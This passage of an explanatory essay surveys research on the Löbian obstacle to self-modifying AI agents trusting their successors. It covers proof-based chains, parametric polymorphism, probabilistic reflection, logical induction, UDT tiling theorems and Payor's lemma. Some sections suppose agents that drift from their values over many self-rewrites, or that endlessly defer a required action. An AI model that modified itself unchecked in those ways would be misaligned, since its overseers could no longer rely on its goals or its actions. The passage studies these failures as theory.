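Letting the program assume that T is consistent, which its designers already believe, does not solve the problem. The program then has a new theory, T plus the statement that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory too. If the program instead assumes the consistency of everything it uses, including this assumption, its theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

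Another change would be to relax the standard, so that the program could accept an action if it is safe, or if the program can prove that the action is acceptable by this same relaxed standard. A chain of such proofs need not end in a proof of safety. By definition, an action that is provably acceptable is acceptable. T can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that every action is acceptable, including the river.

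### Trust that runs out

The simplest way around this problem is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. T1 has the same axioms plus the principle that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same principle about T1, and T3 adds it about T2.

An agent using T3 can approve a successor using T2, because T3 supplies the missing step for proofs in T2. The T2 agent can approve one using T1, which can approve one using T0. The T0 agent can still act, but it cannot approve another agent that uses T0, so the chain ends after three successors. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts at T7 and can rewrite itself seven times, a result they did not find particularly satisfactory.

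Starting with a higher-numbered theory only postpones the last rewrite. One theory includes the principle for every numbered theory, but an agent using it has to give its successor a particular numbered theory. If it picks number 1,000,000, a million rewrites remain. Mathematicians can extend the numbering with infinite numbers called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

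Each generation can also prove less than the one before. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new heads after each cut. The player eventually wins, whatever the order of the cuts. T0 can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove the general statement that covers all heights. T1 can, because it can prove that T0 has a proof for every height and that whatever T0 proves is true. An agent that rewrote itself to become more capable would therefore lose mathematical ability each time.

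### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also ran the chain in the other direction. T0 includes the principle that whatever T1 proves is true, T1 includes the same principle about T2, and so on without end. No theory includes this principle about itself. But the theories are identical apart from their numbers, so T0 can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T1 by raising every number by one. T0 can therefore prove that whatever it proves is true, which makes it inconsistent.

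Their repair attached a condition to each link. The theory with number *n* trusts the next one only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Mathematicians generally believe that no number does. Arithmetic can confirm that any particular number passes, but it cannot prove that every number passes, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. T0 therefore cannot shift all of its proofs up the chain.

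The result is an endless line of agents that can each approve the next. However, T0 proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. In T0, assuming that every number passes the check leads to a contradiction, so T0 proves that some number fails, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. T0 is consistent, but an agent using it would have a false belief about mathematics from the start.

Fallenstein described a better chain in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. The chain came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which is a weaker kind of trust than proving that everything the next theory proves is true. All the theories are sound, meaning they prove only true statements. They still lose a little strength at each link, but by logicians' usual measure the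 loss eventually stops.

Consistency is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose the next theory proves that the world will survive forever, but the world in fact ends on day 500. If the world follows computable rules, a calculation of what happens up to day 500 would show this, and the next theory could prove the result of that calculation. It would then prove both that the world survives and that it doesn't. The earlier theory proves that the next one is consistent, so it can rule out this contradiction and prove that the world will survive.

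The argument does not work for a goal such as "press the button some day", because no finite calculation can show that the button will never get pressed. But Fallenstein and Soares extended it to agents that discount the future, meaning that they give later rewards less weight. Let *u* be the reward on each day, between 0 and 1, and let γ be the weight of that day. An action *a* is at least as good as the default *d* if this holds for every pair of days *N* and *M*:

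$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t\,u_t(a)+\sum_{t=N+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\;\geq\;\sum_{t=0}^{M}\gamma_t\,u_t(d)$$

The first sum is the value the action produces up to day *N*, and the second is the most it could produce after that. If the weight halves every day, everything after day 10 counts for only about a thousandth as much as day 0. If an action were worse than the default, the inequality would fail for some *N* and *M*, and a finite calculation would show this. The same reasoning about consistency then works, and the agent can approve an unlimited series of rewrites. This is a substantial improvement on three generations, but it covers only goals that people can state in this form.

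### Parametric polymorphism

The draft's other main construction lets every generation use exactly the same theory. It is called parametric polymorphism, after a term for computer code that works in the same way on different types of data. The theory adds a symbol K to arithmetic, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. For every sentence φ, it has this axiom:

$$K>0\;\to\;\bigl(\Box\varphi(K)\to\varphi(K-1)\bigr)$$

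In words, if K is positive and the theory proves a sentence about K, then the sentence is true with K − 1 in place of K.

If K is 0, the new axiom has no effect, so everything the theory proves is true, just as in ordinary arithmetic. If K is 1, the axiom amounts to the claim that everything the theory proves is true when K is 0, which the previous step established. The same argument works for 2, 3 and every later number. For sentences that do not mention K, the axiom gives the full principle that they are true if provable, but only when K is positive. The theory cannot prove that K is positive, so Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent.

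For an agent, K can be a number of days. Suppose the bakery program may install a replacement on Monday only if it can prove that there will be no disaster for K days, starting that day. The replacement follows the same rule, so before it acts on Tuesday it will have proved that there will be no disaster for K days from Tuesday. Because of the axiom, the old program can conclude only that there will be none for K − 1 days from Tuesday. But Monday will have passed by then, and it makes up the missing day. If K is 100, Monday and the 99 days from Tuesday make 100. The old program therefore meets its own standard and can approve the replacement, which can do the same for its successor.

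The drawback is that the agent has a guarantee for K days but cannot tell how large K is. People outside the system can see that the argument works for any number, so they know the agent is safe for as long as they like, but the agent cannot prove this itself. It is also unclear what it would mean for a rational agent to believe in such a number, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not propose the theory as a realistic set of beliefs.

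### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day.

The agent considers doing nothing today. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. If its proofs are reliable, somebody will press the button in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to press it today. The next day it reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

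Fallenstein and Soares derived this formally from the claim that everything the agent's theory proves is true. An agent using ZFC, which lacks this claim, cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. They concluded that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as what keeps ZFC from running into the procrastination paradox, and that a good solution to either problem must not bring back the other. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest fixes for the obstacle lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

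The theory with K avoids the paradox. Suppose the agent needs a proof that somebody will press the button within K days. The agent cannot prove that K is greater than 0, and if K is 0, the button must be pressed today, so the agent presses it. But for the same reason, it could never leave the button for a better successor to press tomorrow.

The paradox requires that there be no last day and no penalty for waiting. With a deadline, an agent on the last day has nobody to pass the job to, and with discounting, pressing the button sooner is better. Real agents usually have a deadline or discount the future, so the paradox is not much use as a forecast. It is more useful as a test of proposed rules for self-trust, because an agent whose reasoning leads it never to press the button has proved something false. Fallenstein and Soares also noticed that the informal argument doesn't mention formal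 systems and requires only that the agent have enough trust in its successor's reasoning. They took this as a sign that the difficulty extends beyond proofs, and reported that a system using probabilities had run into almost the same paradox.

### What remained unsolved

These results were described as partial solutions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had shown that a line of agents could continue without trust falling below a fixed level, but only with theories that no sensible agent would adopt. They had no formalism for agents that act on probabilistic self-trust. Fallenstein and Soares hoped that better solutions would follow, and warned against accepting plausible reasoning about self-modification before someone had a working formal version.

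The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to the draft within months, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver had a method for cases where one agent must accept another's judgement about a particular action. Self-modification is harder, because the first agent must endorse every judgement the second might make. One of his suggestions was to forbid the second agent from acting and use it only to prove theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring it from changing some parts of its code. That may be a sensible precaution, but it does not solve the original problem of how an agent could approve changes to any part of itself.

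### Whether safe self-modification needs proofs

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience in AI and software verification, argued with Fallenstein about whether the obstacle mattered in practice. Steinhardt proposed a concrete scheme. A program repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates a number called utility. Somebody wants to replace the part that chooses actions, and has to check that from some time *N* onwards the new version always gets a higher utility than the old one would have:

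$$\exists N\;\forall n>N:\;u_{\text{new}}(n)>u_{\text{old}}(n)$$

Steinhardt thought that no method could decide this for every possible replacement. But the AI chooses its replacement, so it can pick one that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every transition between groups that might occur, including any it is unsure about. A computer can check everything that could happen in a finite model, and engineers had already done this successfully for fairly complex systems. Steinhardt added that one could instead require every change to come with a proof that it is safe. Amin has since proposed a similar rule for self-improving systems in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, in light of progress in verification and language models.

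Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with this requirement, and that the obstacle had nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt trusted the scheme because he believed that a change proven safe would be safe. Fallenstein wanted the AI to be able to reason the same way about its successor, but Löb's theorem blocks that step. Detailed analysis might be enough for the next version, but Fallenstein was thinking about the millionth, whose design the first AI would not be smart enough to understand. The first AI would therefore need a general argument that each version builds only safe successors.

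Steinhardt's approach works for many ordinary changes. An agent could prove that a new sorting routine always returns the same list as the old one. If its standard is to do no worse than with its present code, and speed doesn't matter, it can install the routine without trusting its own proofs in general. The approach doesn't help with a successor that will make better decisions than the agent can foresee, which is the case Fallenstein cared about.

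Fallenstein tried to pin down the disagreement with a thought experiment in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain wants to become superintelligent and keep its values. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, checking them with careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with very different values or stop functioning, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and didn't make a billion of them. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes. A convincing case that ordinary reasoning was enough would have changed Fallenstein's mind.

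The arithmetic supports Fallenstein's position. If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of doing damage, about a thousand of them will. For a 99 per cent chance of no damage, the risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred billion. But this argument assumes that mistakes are permanent. An emulation that kept backups and tested itself regularly could tolerate many more mistakes, as long as it could still recognise them and wanted to correct them.

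Steinhardt did not think the emulation captured his main objection. He found the case for studying Löb's theorem very abstract and thought it unintuitive that human reasoning would run into the obstacle. Every concrete example he could think of from AI and program verification suggested otherwise. Fallenstein answered that the toy models were concrete, and that nobody could describe a real general AI that met the obstacle because nobody could yet describe any at all.

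By the end they nearly agreed on what divided them. Fallenstein's objection to ordinary human reasoning was that it is too unreliable for a self-modifying AI, not that it runs into Löb's theorem. Steinhardt thought the existence of human reasoning made it likely that some similar kind of reasoning would avoid the theorem and still be safe enough for such an AI. Fallenstein considered this possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find such reasoning. Neither could settle the matter with a proof, because it concerned forms of reasoning that nobody had yet specified.

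### Which agents the theorem covers

The derivation requires that the agent act only on proofs in a fixed theory, that its successor use that theory or a stronger one, and that the agent approve the successor by showing that whatever this theory proves about actions is true. Fallenstein's chain avoids the theorem by requiring only consistency, and the sorting routine avoids it because the agent compares two pieces of code directly.

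The three conditions behind Löb's theorem can also hold for belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used to model agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. It also presents two logics that avoid the obstacle. The problem therefore extends beyond arithmetic, but it still depends on rules that a reasoner might not follow. For instance, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that makes estimates from heuristic arguments and revises them later, and suggests that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent such a reasoner from trusting itself.

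The theorem by itself rules out one way for one class of agents to justify trust in a successor, however much computing power they have. It leaves open whether agents that reason in other ways would have the same difficulty.

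## Evidence from other formalisms: how much of the obstacle was an artefact

Yudkowsky conceded that the Löbian obstacle might come from formal logic, and since 2013 several researchers have taken up his challenge to show how probabilistic reasoning resolves it. Their results are the most direct test of the critics' charge, because they address the same question about trust with different mathematics.

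To meet the challenge, an agent must be able to rely on its successor's judgement without contradicting itself or knowing in advance what the successor will decide. Avoiding the obstacle from Löb's theorem is not enough, since an agent that never thinks about its successor avoids it too.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

MIRI started with logic partly because logicians had long known how to write sentences that refer to themselves, while probability theory had no such tools. There was also a famous theorem in the way. In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that a system might still be able to describe the probabilities it assigns to its own sentences. He worked the idea out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and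 MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Yudkowsky gave the main principle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013):

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\bigl(a<P(\text{‘}\varphi\text{’})<b\bigr)=1$$

In words, if the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does.

The word "strictly" prevents paradoxes. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if you assign it 29 per cent and false if you assign it 30 per cent, so someone who knew their own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign it any probability. Christiano's system can access its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as you like but never zero. It assigns the sentence almost exactly 30 per cent.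 It assigns a probability of 100 per cent to that figure being between 29.99 and 30.001 per cent, but only about 30 per cent to its being below 30 per cent.

However, nobody could compute these probabilities. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable assignment exists, but it doesn't give a way to find one. Yudkowsky wrote that the obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

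In the comments, one reader gave a case where the principle seems too weak to guide decisions. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is less than 10 per cent", so that the agent gives G a probability of 10 per cent. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, which makes it worth $9 on average. Option B pays $5. The agent should take A, but the reader found probabilities that obey the principle and lead it to take B. An agent that is certain it will take B can believe almost anything about what would happen if it took A, and because it takes B, it never tests those beliefs. It can believe, for example, that G would then be more likely true than false, which makes A look worth less than $5.

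### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong checked whether a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would hold. He followed the usual proof but replaced "the system proves P" with "the system gives P at least a certain probability".

The proof fails at the step where a system that proves a sentence L also proves that it proves L. Suppose L is equivalent to "if I am at least 90 per cent sure of L, then P". Because the system knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, it has to be at least, say, 91 per cent sure of L before it can be certain that it is at least 90 per cent sure. The argument then establishes only "if I am at least 91 per cent sure of L, then P". That sentence is weaker than L, so however small the margin is, the system has not proved L and the remaining steps don't follow.

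Another proof might have worked, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample, using the false sentence 1 = 2. The system can disprove this sentence, and it can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one. It can therefore prove that it gives 1 = 2 a probability below 90 per cent. It can then prove "if the system gives 1 = 2 a probability of at least 90 per cent, then 1 = 2", because a conditional with a false first half is true. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would also prove that 1 = 2, which it doesn't.

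A consistent logical system cannot do this. To show that it never proves 1 = 2, it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The rules of probability provide a substitute for that proof, because a reasoner's confidence in a sentence and its confidence in the negation must sum to 1.

This means the bakery's delivery program no longer has to prove that whatever its replacement proves about deliveries is true. It can rely on a weaker belief, which Löb's theorem does not forbid, that if the replacement assigns a 99 per cent probability to the bread arriving by seven, the bread very probably will. But as Demski and colleagues point out, Armstrong did not go on to give a positive result about tiling. He had removed an objection to self-trust but had not shown that it was justified, and the procrastination paradox was still a danger.

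### Oracles that allow agents to foresee each other

Fallenstein, Christiano and Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, used reflective oracles to find another way for agents to reason about equally powerful agents. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. For instance, a program can use the oracle to check whether another program will play heads with probability above one half. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

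That freedom resolves the game of matching pennies, in which Anna wants to match Ben's choice and Ben wants to differ from hers. Each asks the oracle about the other. If the oracle answers both with a fair coin flip, each plays heads exactly half the time, so a random answer is correct for both questions. This avoids a contradiction even though each player has perfect information about how the other will behave.

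Reflective oracles improve on exact simulation because an agent no longer has to be larger than the agents it reasons about, so it can treat a world that contains copies of itself as an ordinary hypothesis. But its trust in other agents still rests on predicting them. Demski has compared the method to prophecy, because every computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. A tiling result built on reflective oracles would show that an agent can trust a successor whose behaviour it foresees, which hardly anybody doubted.

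### Logical induction

The next attempt, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), produced an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revises them each day while a slow theorem prover supplies proofs.

"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning in terms of a stock market. Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the share's price. Each trader follows a program that runs reasonably fast. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a share in a sentence and a share in its negation together cost 80 cents. A trader can buy both and make 20 cents whichever one is true, without understanding the sentence. A reasoner that kept making this mistake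 would lose money without limit, so a logical inductor has to learn to stop.

The logical induction algorithm combines all the traders into a single large one, then searches by brute force for prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. The trader gains at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar. Suitable prices always exist because the definition requires traders to change their orders smoothly as the price changes. That requirement also handles paradoxes. A share that pays out if its own price is below 80 cents on a given day ends up priced so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on.

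The important result for tiling concerns the reasoner's later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues put it roughly like this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi\mid\mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\bigr)\gtrsim p$$

Suppose the reasoner now thinks φ is unlikely. Its probability for φ, given that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, is still at least about 95 per cent. To trust its later self in this way, it needs to know only that its later self will have thought about φ for longer, not what that self will have worked out. The bakery's program lacked this kind of trust.

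The reasoner has good reason not to trust its later self on some sentences, such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below one half". If it learns that this probability will be exactly one half, it can tell that the sentence is false. The exact theorem uses blurred thresholds to let the reasoner overrule its later self in such cases and defer to it otherwise.

Logical inductors also come to trust formal systems in a way that the agents in the 2013 draft could not. One that works from Peano arithmetic learns to assign high probability to the failure of any particular search for a contradiction in arithmetic, however long the search runs, though it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. Its confidence comes from experience, much like a working mathematician's, and is compatible with Gödel's theorem.

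### Trust with no date attached

The main objection to logical induction is that its guarantees hold only in the limit. If the bakery's program were a logical inductor, its beliefs about its replacement would eventually become trustworthy, but it has to decide on Monday. Someone could replace its beliefs on the first billion days with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of the sentences that its theory proves. If such a function existed, you could find out whether any sentence is provable by waiting until the deadline and checking the price the inductor assigns to it, but no general method for deciding provability can exist. They also acknowledged that the algorithm has "abysmal runtime", cannot direct its computation towards a question that matters,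 and is not intended for practical use.

The guarantee for logical inductors holds only in the limit. That is enough to show convincingly that a reasoner can trust its own later beliefs without contradiction. It is much less useful as a reason to approve a particular self-modification, because an agent might make a fatal one long before the guarantee takes effect. A theory of tiling must also cover how an agent acts on its beliefs, and a logical inductor only forms them.

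### Agents that maximise expected utility

In 2025, Demski and colleagues turned to decision-making and offered what they call mathematical sketches of tiling theorems. Their agents choose the action with the highest expected utility. They follow updateless decision theory (UDT) because more familiar decision theories give agents a reason to rewrite themselves.

In one standard example, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs $10. An agent that decides using what it now knows will refuse, so before the flip it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays anyway,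 so it has no need to rewrite itself.

The theorems compare each self-modifying action, which forces the agent to respond in a fixed way to some other observation, with a harmless action that looks the same from the outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits. The question is whether an agent would ever strictly prefer the real modification.

Any theorem of this kind has to assume that the world is fair, since in an unfair world agents could lose utility just for leaving their own code alone. In the simplest version of the assumption, utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. In a fair world, an agent can lose utility for walking east, because it could have walked in another direction, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python.

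Given that assumption, it takes only a few lines to prove that an agent using a variant called UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and a fair world rewards both equally. Demski and colleagues found this result "not very satisfying". The agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decision to trust. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign that someone has simplified the problem away, and that warning seems to apply here.

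### The red and green buttons

An earlier variant, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time while remaining uncertain about its other choices. This is more realistic but creates a new problem. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must choose between a red button and a green one. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask it to choose again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

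Pressing green twice is obviously best. But suppose that the agent thinks its other instance will press red with probability *q*. Pressing red is then worth 5*q* dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*). Red is the better choice if

$$5q>10(1-q),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad q>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

At *q* = 0.8, for instance, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2. An agent that expects itself to press red with a probability above two thirds will press red, and if both instances expect this, they will both be right and get $5.

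This agent has a good reason to modify itself. If it could press green now and also force its other instance to press green, it would get $10. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't tile in this situation, though Löb's theorem isn't the cause. The failure also depends on the small detail that the agent knows which attempt it is on. If it didn't, both choices would be responses to the same observation, and it would press green every time.

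Another theorem rules out the problem by assumption. Policy Coordination assumes that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own. The button example violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better overall but pressing green once looks worse. With Policy Coordination and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result either. They wrote that the agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that it believes its own decisions are good, not from any feature of how it decides.

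### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

Their remaining theorem is closer to what MIRI wanted in 2013. The agent does not know what it will do later, only that its later action will be whatever the UDT 1.0 rule recommends. The theorem needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the response to one other observation, and that response is not itself a modification. |
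| Fine-Grained Fairness | A modification is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the later action comes from choosing the best pair of actions for both occasions, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair it can name. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
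| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule. |

Suppose that on Monday the bakery's program considers fixing its response to a closed bridge on Tuesday. Write *a<sub>m</sub>* for this modification, *â<sub>m</sub>* for its harmless twin and *ā* for the response it would force. Let *a* stand for any action on Monday that changes no code, *a*′ for any response on Tuesday, and *a*\* for whatever the program will in fact choose on Tuesday. In outline, the proof is:

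$$E(u\mid a_m)=E(u\mid\hat a_m,\bar a)\le\max_{a,a'}E(u\mid a,a')\le\max_a E(u\mid a,a^{*})=\max_a E(u\mid a)$$

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that forcing the response is worth the same as already being disposed to give it, which cannot be worth more than the best possible pair of actions for the two days. Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination lead the program to expect that its own choice on Tuesday will do at least as well as that pair. Since the program knows that it follows the rule, this is the same as acting well on Monday and leaving Tuesday's choice alone, so it has no reason to prefer the modification.

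This answers Yudkowsky's challenge, because the agent trusts its later choice by reasoning about how it will make that choice. But Demski and colleagues call the limits it assumes on self-modification severe, and the proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Handling those properly would require something like Christiano's system, which is uncomputable.

They single out Faith in Joint Argmax as a further weakness. The agent must either know exactly how good its later action will be or overestimate it, though it doesn't have to know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. This comes close to violating the requirement that an agent should not have to predict its successor.

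The theorem also leaves out the most common reason for a rewrite, which is to plan better. No replacement could plan better routes than an agent that already calculates every expected value perfectly. The theorem concerns whether the agent would leave its later decisions alone, while the question for the bakery's program was whether it could hand them over to something smarter. And "does not strictly prefer" allows for ties, in which the agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not.

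### Disputes about fairness and learning

Fine-Grained Fairness can also be challenged, because it treats fixing a later choice in advance as equivalent to making it later, and an agent may learn different things about the world from the two decisions. If a person programs an AI today to take some action, that choice is probably correlated with the choices of other people. If the AI decides for itself a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice is more likely to be correlated with those of other advanced machines. An agent that cares about these correlations could have good reason to decide now. Demski has granted that ruling this out requires a big assumption, but he expects every tiling theorem to need a similar assumption, so he thinks the useful question is under which conditions a design tiles.

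He has also pointed out that an updateless agent may fail to learn what to value. Suppose it thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be the thing that is valuable, and will find out which. It can make 100 units of value from rainbows if rainbows matter, or 90 units from puppies, which are harder to make, if puppies matter. Making whichever turns out to matter yields 95 units on average, while always making rainbows yields only 50, so the agent should learn which matters and act on that.

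But suppose each set of values also counts what happens in the other world. Always making rainbows now scores 200 if rainbows matter and nothing if puppies do, for an average of 100. Making whichever turns out to matter still averages 95. The agent will therefore make rainbows even after it has learned that puppies matter. Such an agent might never want to change its decision theory, but that stability would not help anyone who cared about puppies.

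### Attempts to do without omniscience

All three 2025 theorems assume that the agent can calculate its expected utilities exactly. Demski and colleagues planned to replace this assumption with logical induction, but had difficulty with both the agent's prior beliefs and the size of its observations.

A UDT agent acts on commitments it would have made at the start, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be a mistake to stay bound by commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. Their example is a version of Omega's game in which the coin is biased and you see some practice flips first. If Omega's prediction takes those flips into account, you should too, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you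 should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Nobody yet knows how to make a logical inductor reason this way about facts it has worked out for itself.

Size is a difficulty because an agent's "observation" now has to include everything it currently believes. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to only a finite list of sentences at any time. A sentence reporting all those probabilities would be far longer than any on the list, so the agent assigns it no probability. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified form of logical induction that deals with this, but other problems remain. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a form of UDT for such reasoners, but it was not very good, and the attempt yielded no tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues expect the results to be "woefully unrealistic" even if their current conjectures work.

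*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned 2026 paper on a personal website, goes further. It starts from the theorem with five assumptions but allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice. If the error is at most ε, no modification looks more than ε better than leaving the code alone. The paper then considers a learning agent whose average error shrinks towards zero, and concludes that its average preference for modifying itself also shrinks towards zero. This version still requires some structure in how the agent's choices affect each other. The paper proposes dropping that requirement if the agent commits to exploring, by trying every combination of ordinary actions again and again, though less and less often.

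These results deserve caution, partly because of where they appeared, but also because an average can go to zero while exceptions continue forever. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to rewrite itself on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That is only 20 days in the first million, so its average preference is tiny, but a single bad rewrite could be permanent. Exploration has a similar problem, because some combinations of actions may be too dangerous to try even once. If the proofs are right, the paper has replaced perfect knowledge with learning from repeated experience, which helps most where mistakes do little harm.

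### The effect survives limited computing power

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems that can only write and check proofs of limited length. This result is evidence against the view that the theorem matters only for hypothetical machines with unlimited time.

A limit on proof length does allow one solution, which is to check every proof within the limit. There are only finitely many proofs of up to, say, a hundred symbols, so an agent could in principle search them all for a proof of a given sentence. It would then have either proved the sentence or established that no proof that short exists. Either way, it can show that if a proof of up to a hundred symbols exists, the sentence is true. But with an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 20<sup>100</sup> strings of that length to check. An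 agent that justified its trust this way would need vastly more computing power than its successor, and a useful successor is supposed to be at least as capable as its maker.

Critch was mainly interested in a useful effect of the theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. They can prove from the code that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove that both cooperate, and so they do. The same theorem that prevents the bakery's program from approving its replacement lets these programs cooperate, even when their proofs have to be short.

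### Demski's reasons for leaving the Löbian approach

Probabilistic reasoning removes the obstacle, but it also removes this route to cooperation, as Demski observed in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023). He has since lost interest in tiling based on Löb's theorem, partly because probabilistic results seem strong enough to him and their solutions seem much less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value better describes how agents behave. And he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong, than try to prove that every single action is safe. Demski has spent years on the tiling problem, so his change of mind is strong evidence that the proof-based framework was a poor one, though he left it for what he thought was a better way to study the same problem.

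He still expects something like Löbian reasoning to matter when agents cooperate. For that purpose he prefers Payor's lemma, a related theorem that is easier to prove:

$$\text{If }\vdash\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x,\text{ then }\vdash x$$

In *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (2025), Demski reads □*x* as belief in *x*, □*x* → *x* as the reliability of that belief, and □(□*x* → *x*) as trust in it. By Löb's theorem, you can trust such a belief only if you already hold it. In ordinary uncertain reasoning, however, someone with a lottery ticket can be confident that their belief about it is accurate while thinking that the ticket will almost certainly lose. Under Payor's lemma, *x* is provable if the system can prove that trust in *x* would be enough to bring *x* about.

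Payor's lemma copes better with uncertainty than Löb's theorem because its proof assumes less. The proof of Löb's theorem combines beliefs, which lowers confidence. If you are just over 90 per cent sure of "if A, then B" and just over 90 per cent sure of A, you can only conclude that B is more than 80 per cent likely. The proof of Payor's lemma needs only the rule that if A provably implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so no confidence is lost. Demski proved a probabilistic version on that basis, but he introduced it with the words "too good to be true?" and was not sure that his axioms were consistent with the rest of probability theory. Later that year, Yudhister Kumar argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) that the lemma also holds in Christiano's system, which is known to be consistent.

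The lemma has not yet led to a general way of making decisions. Agents can use it to cooperate in a game where everyone already knows what "cooperate" means, but Demski did not know how to extend it to arbitrary problems. The reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the lemma's use for cooperation under uncertainty as something that might work.

### What vanished, what changed and what stayed

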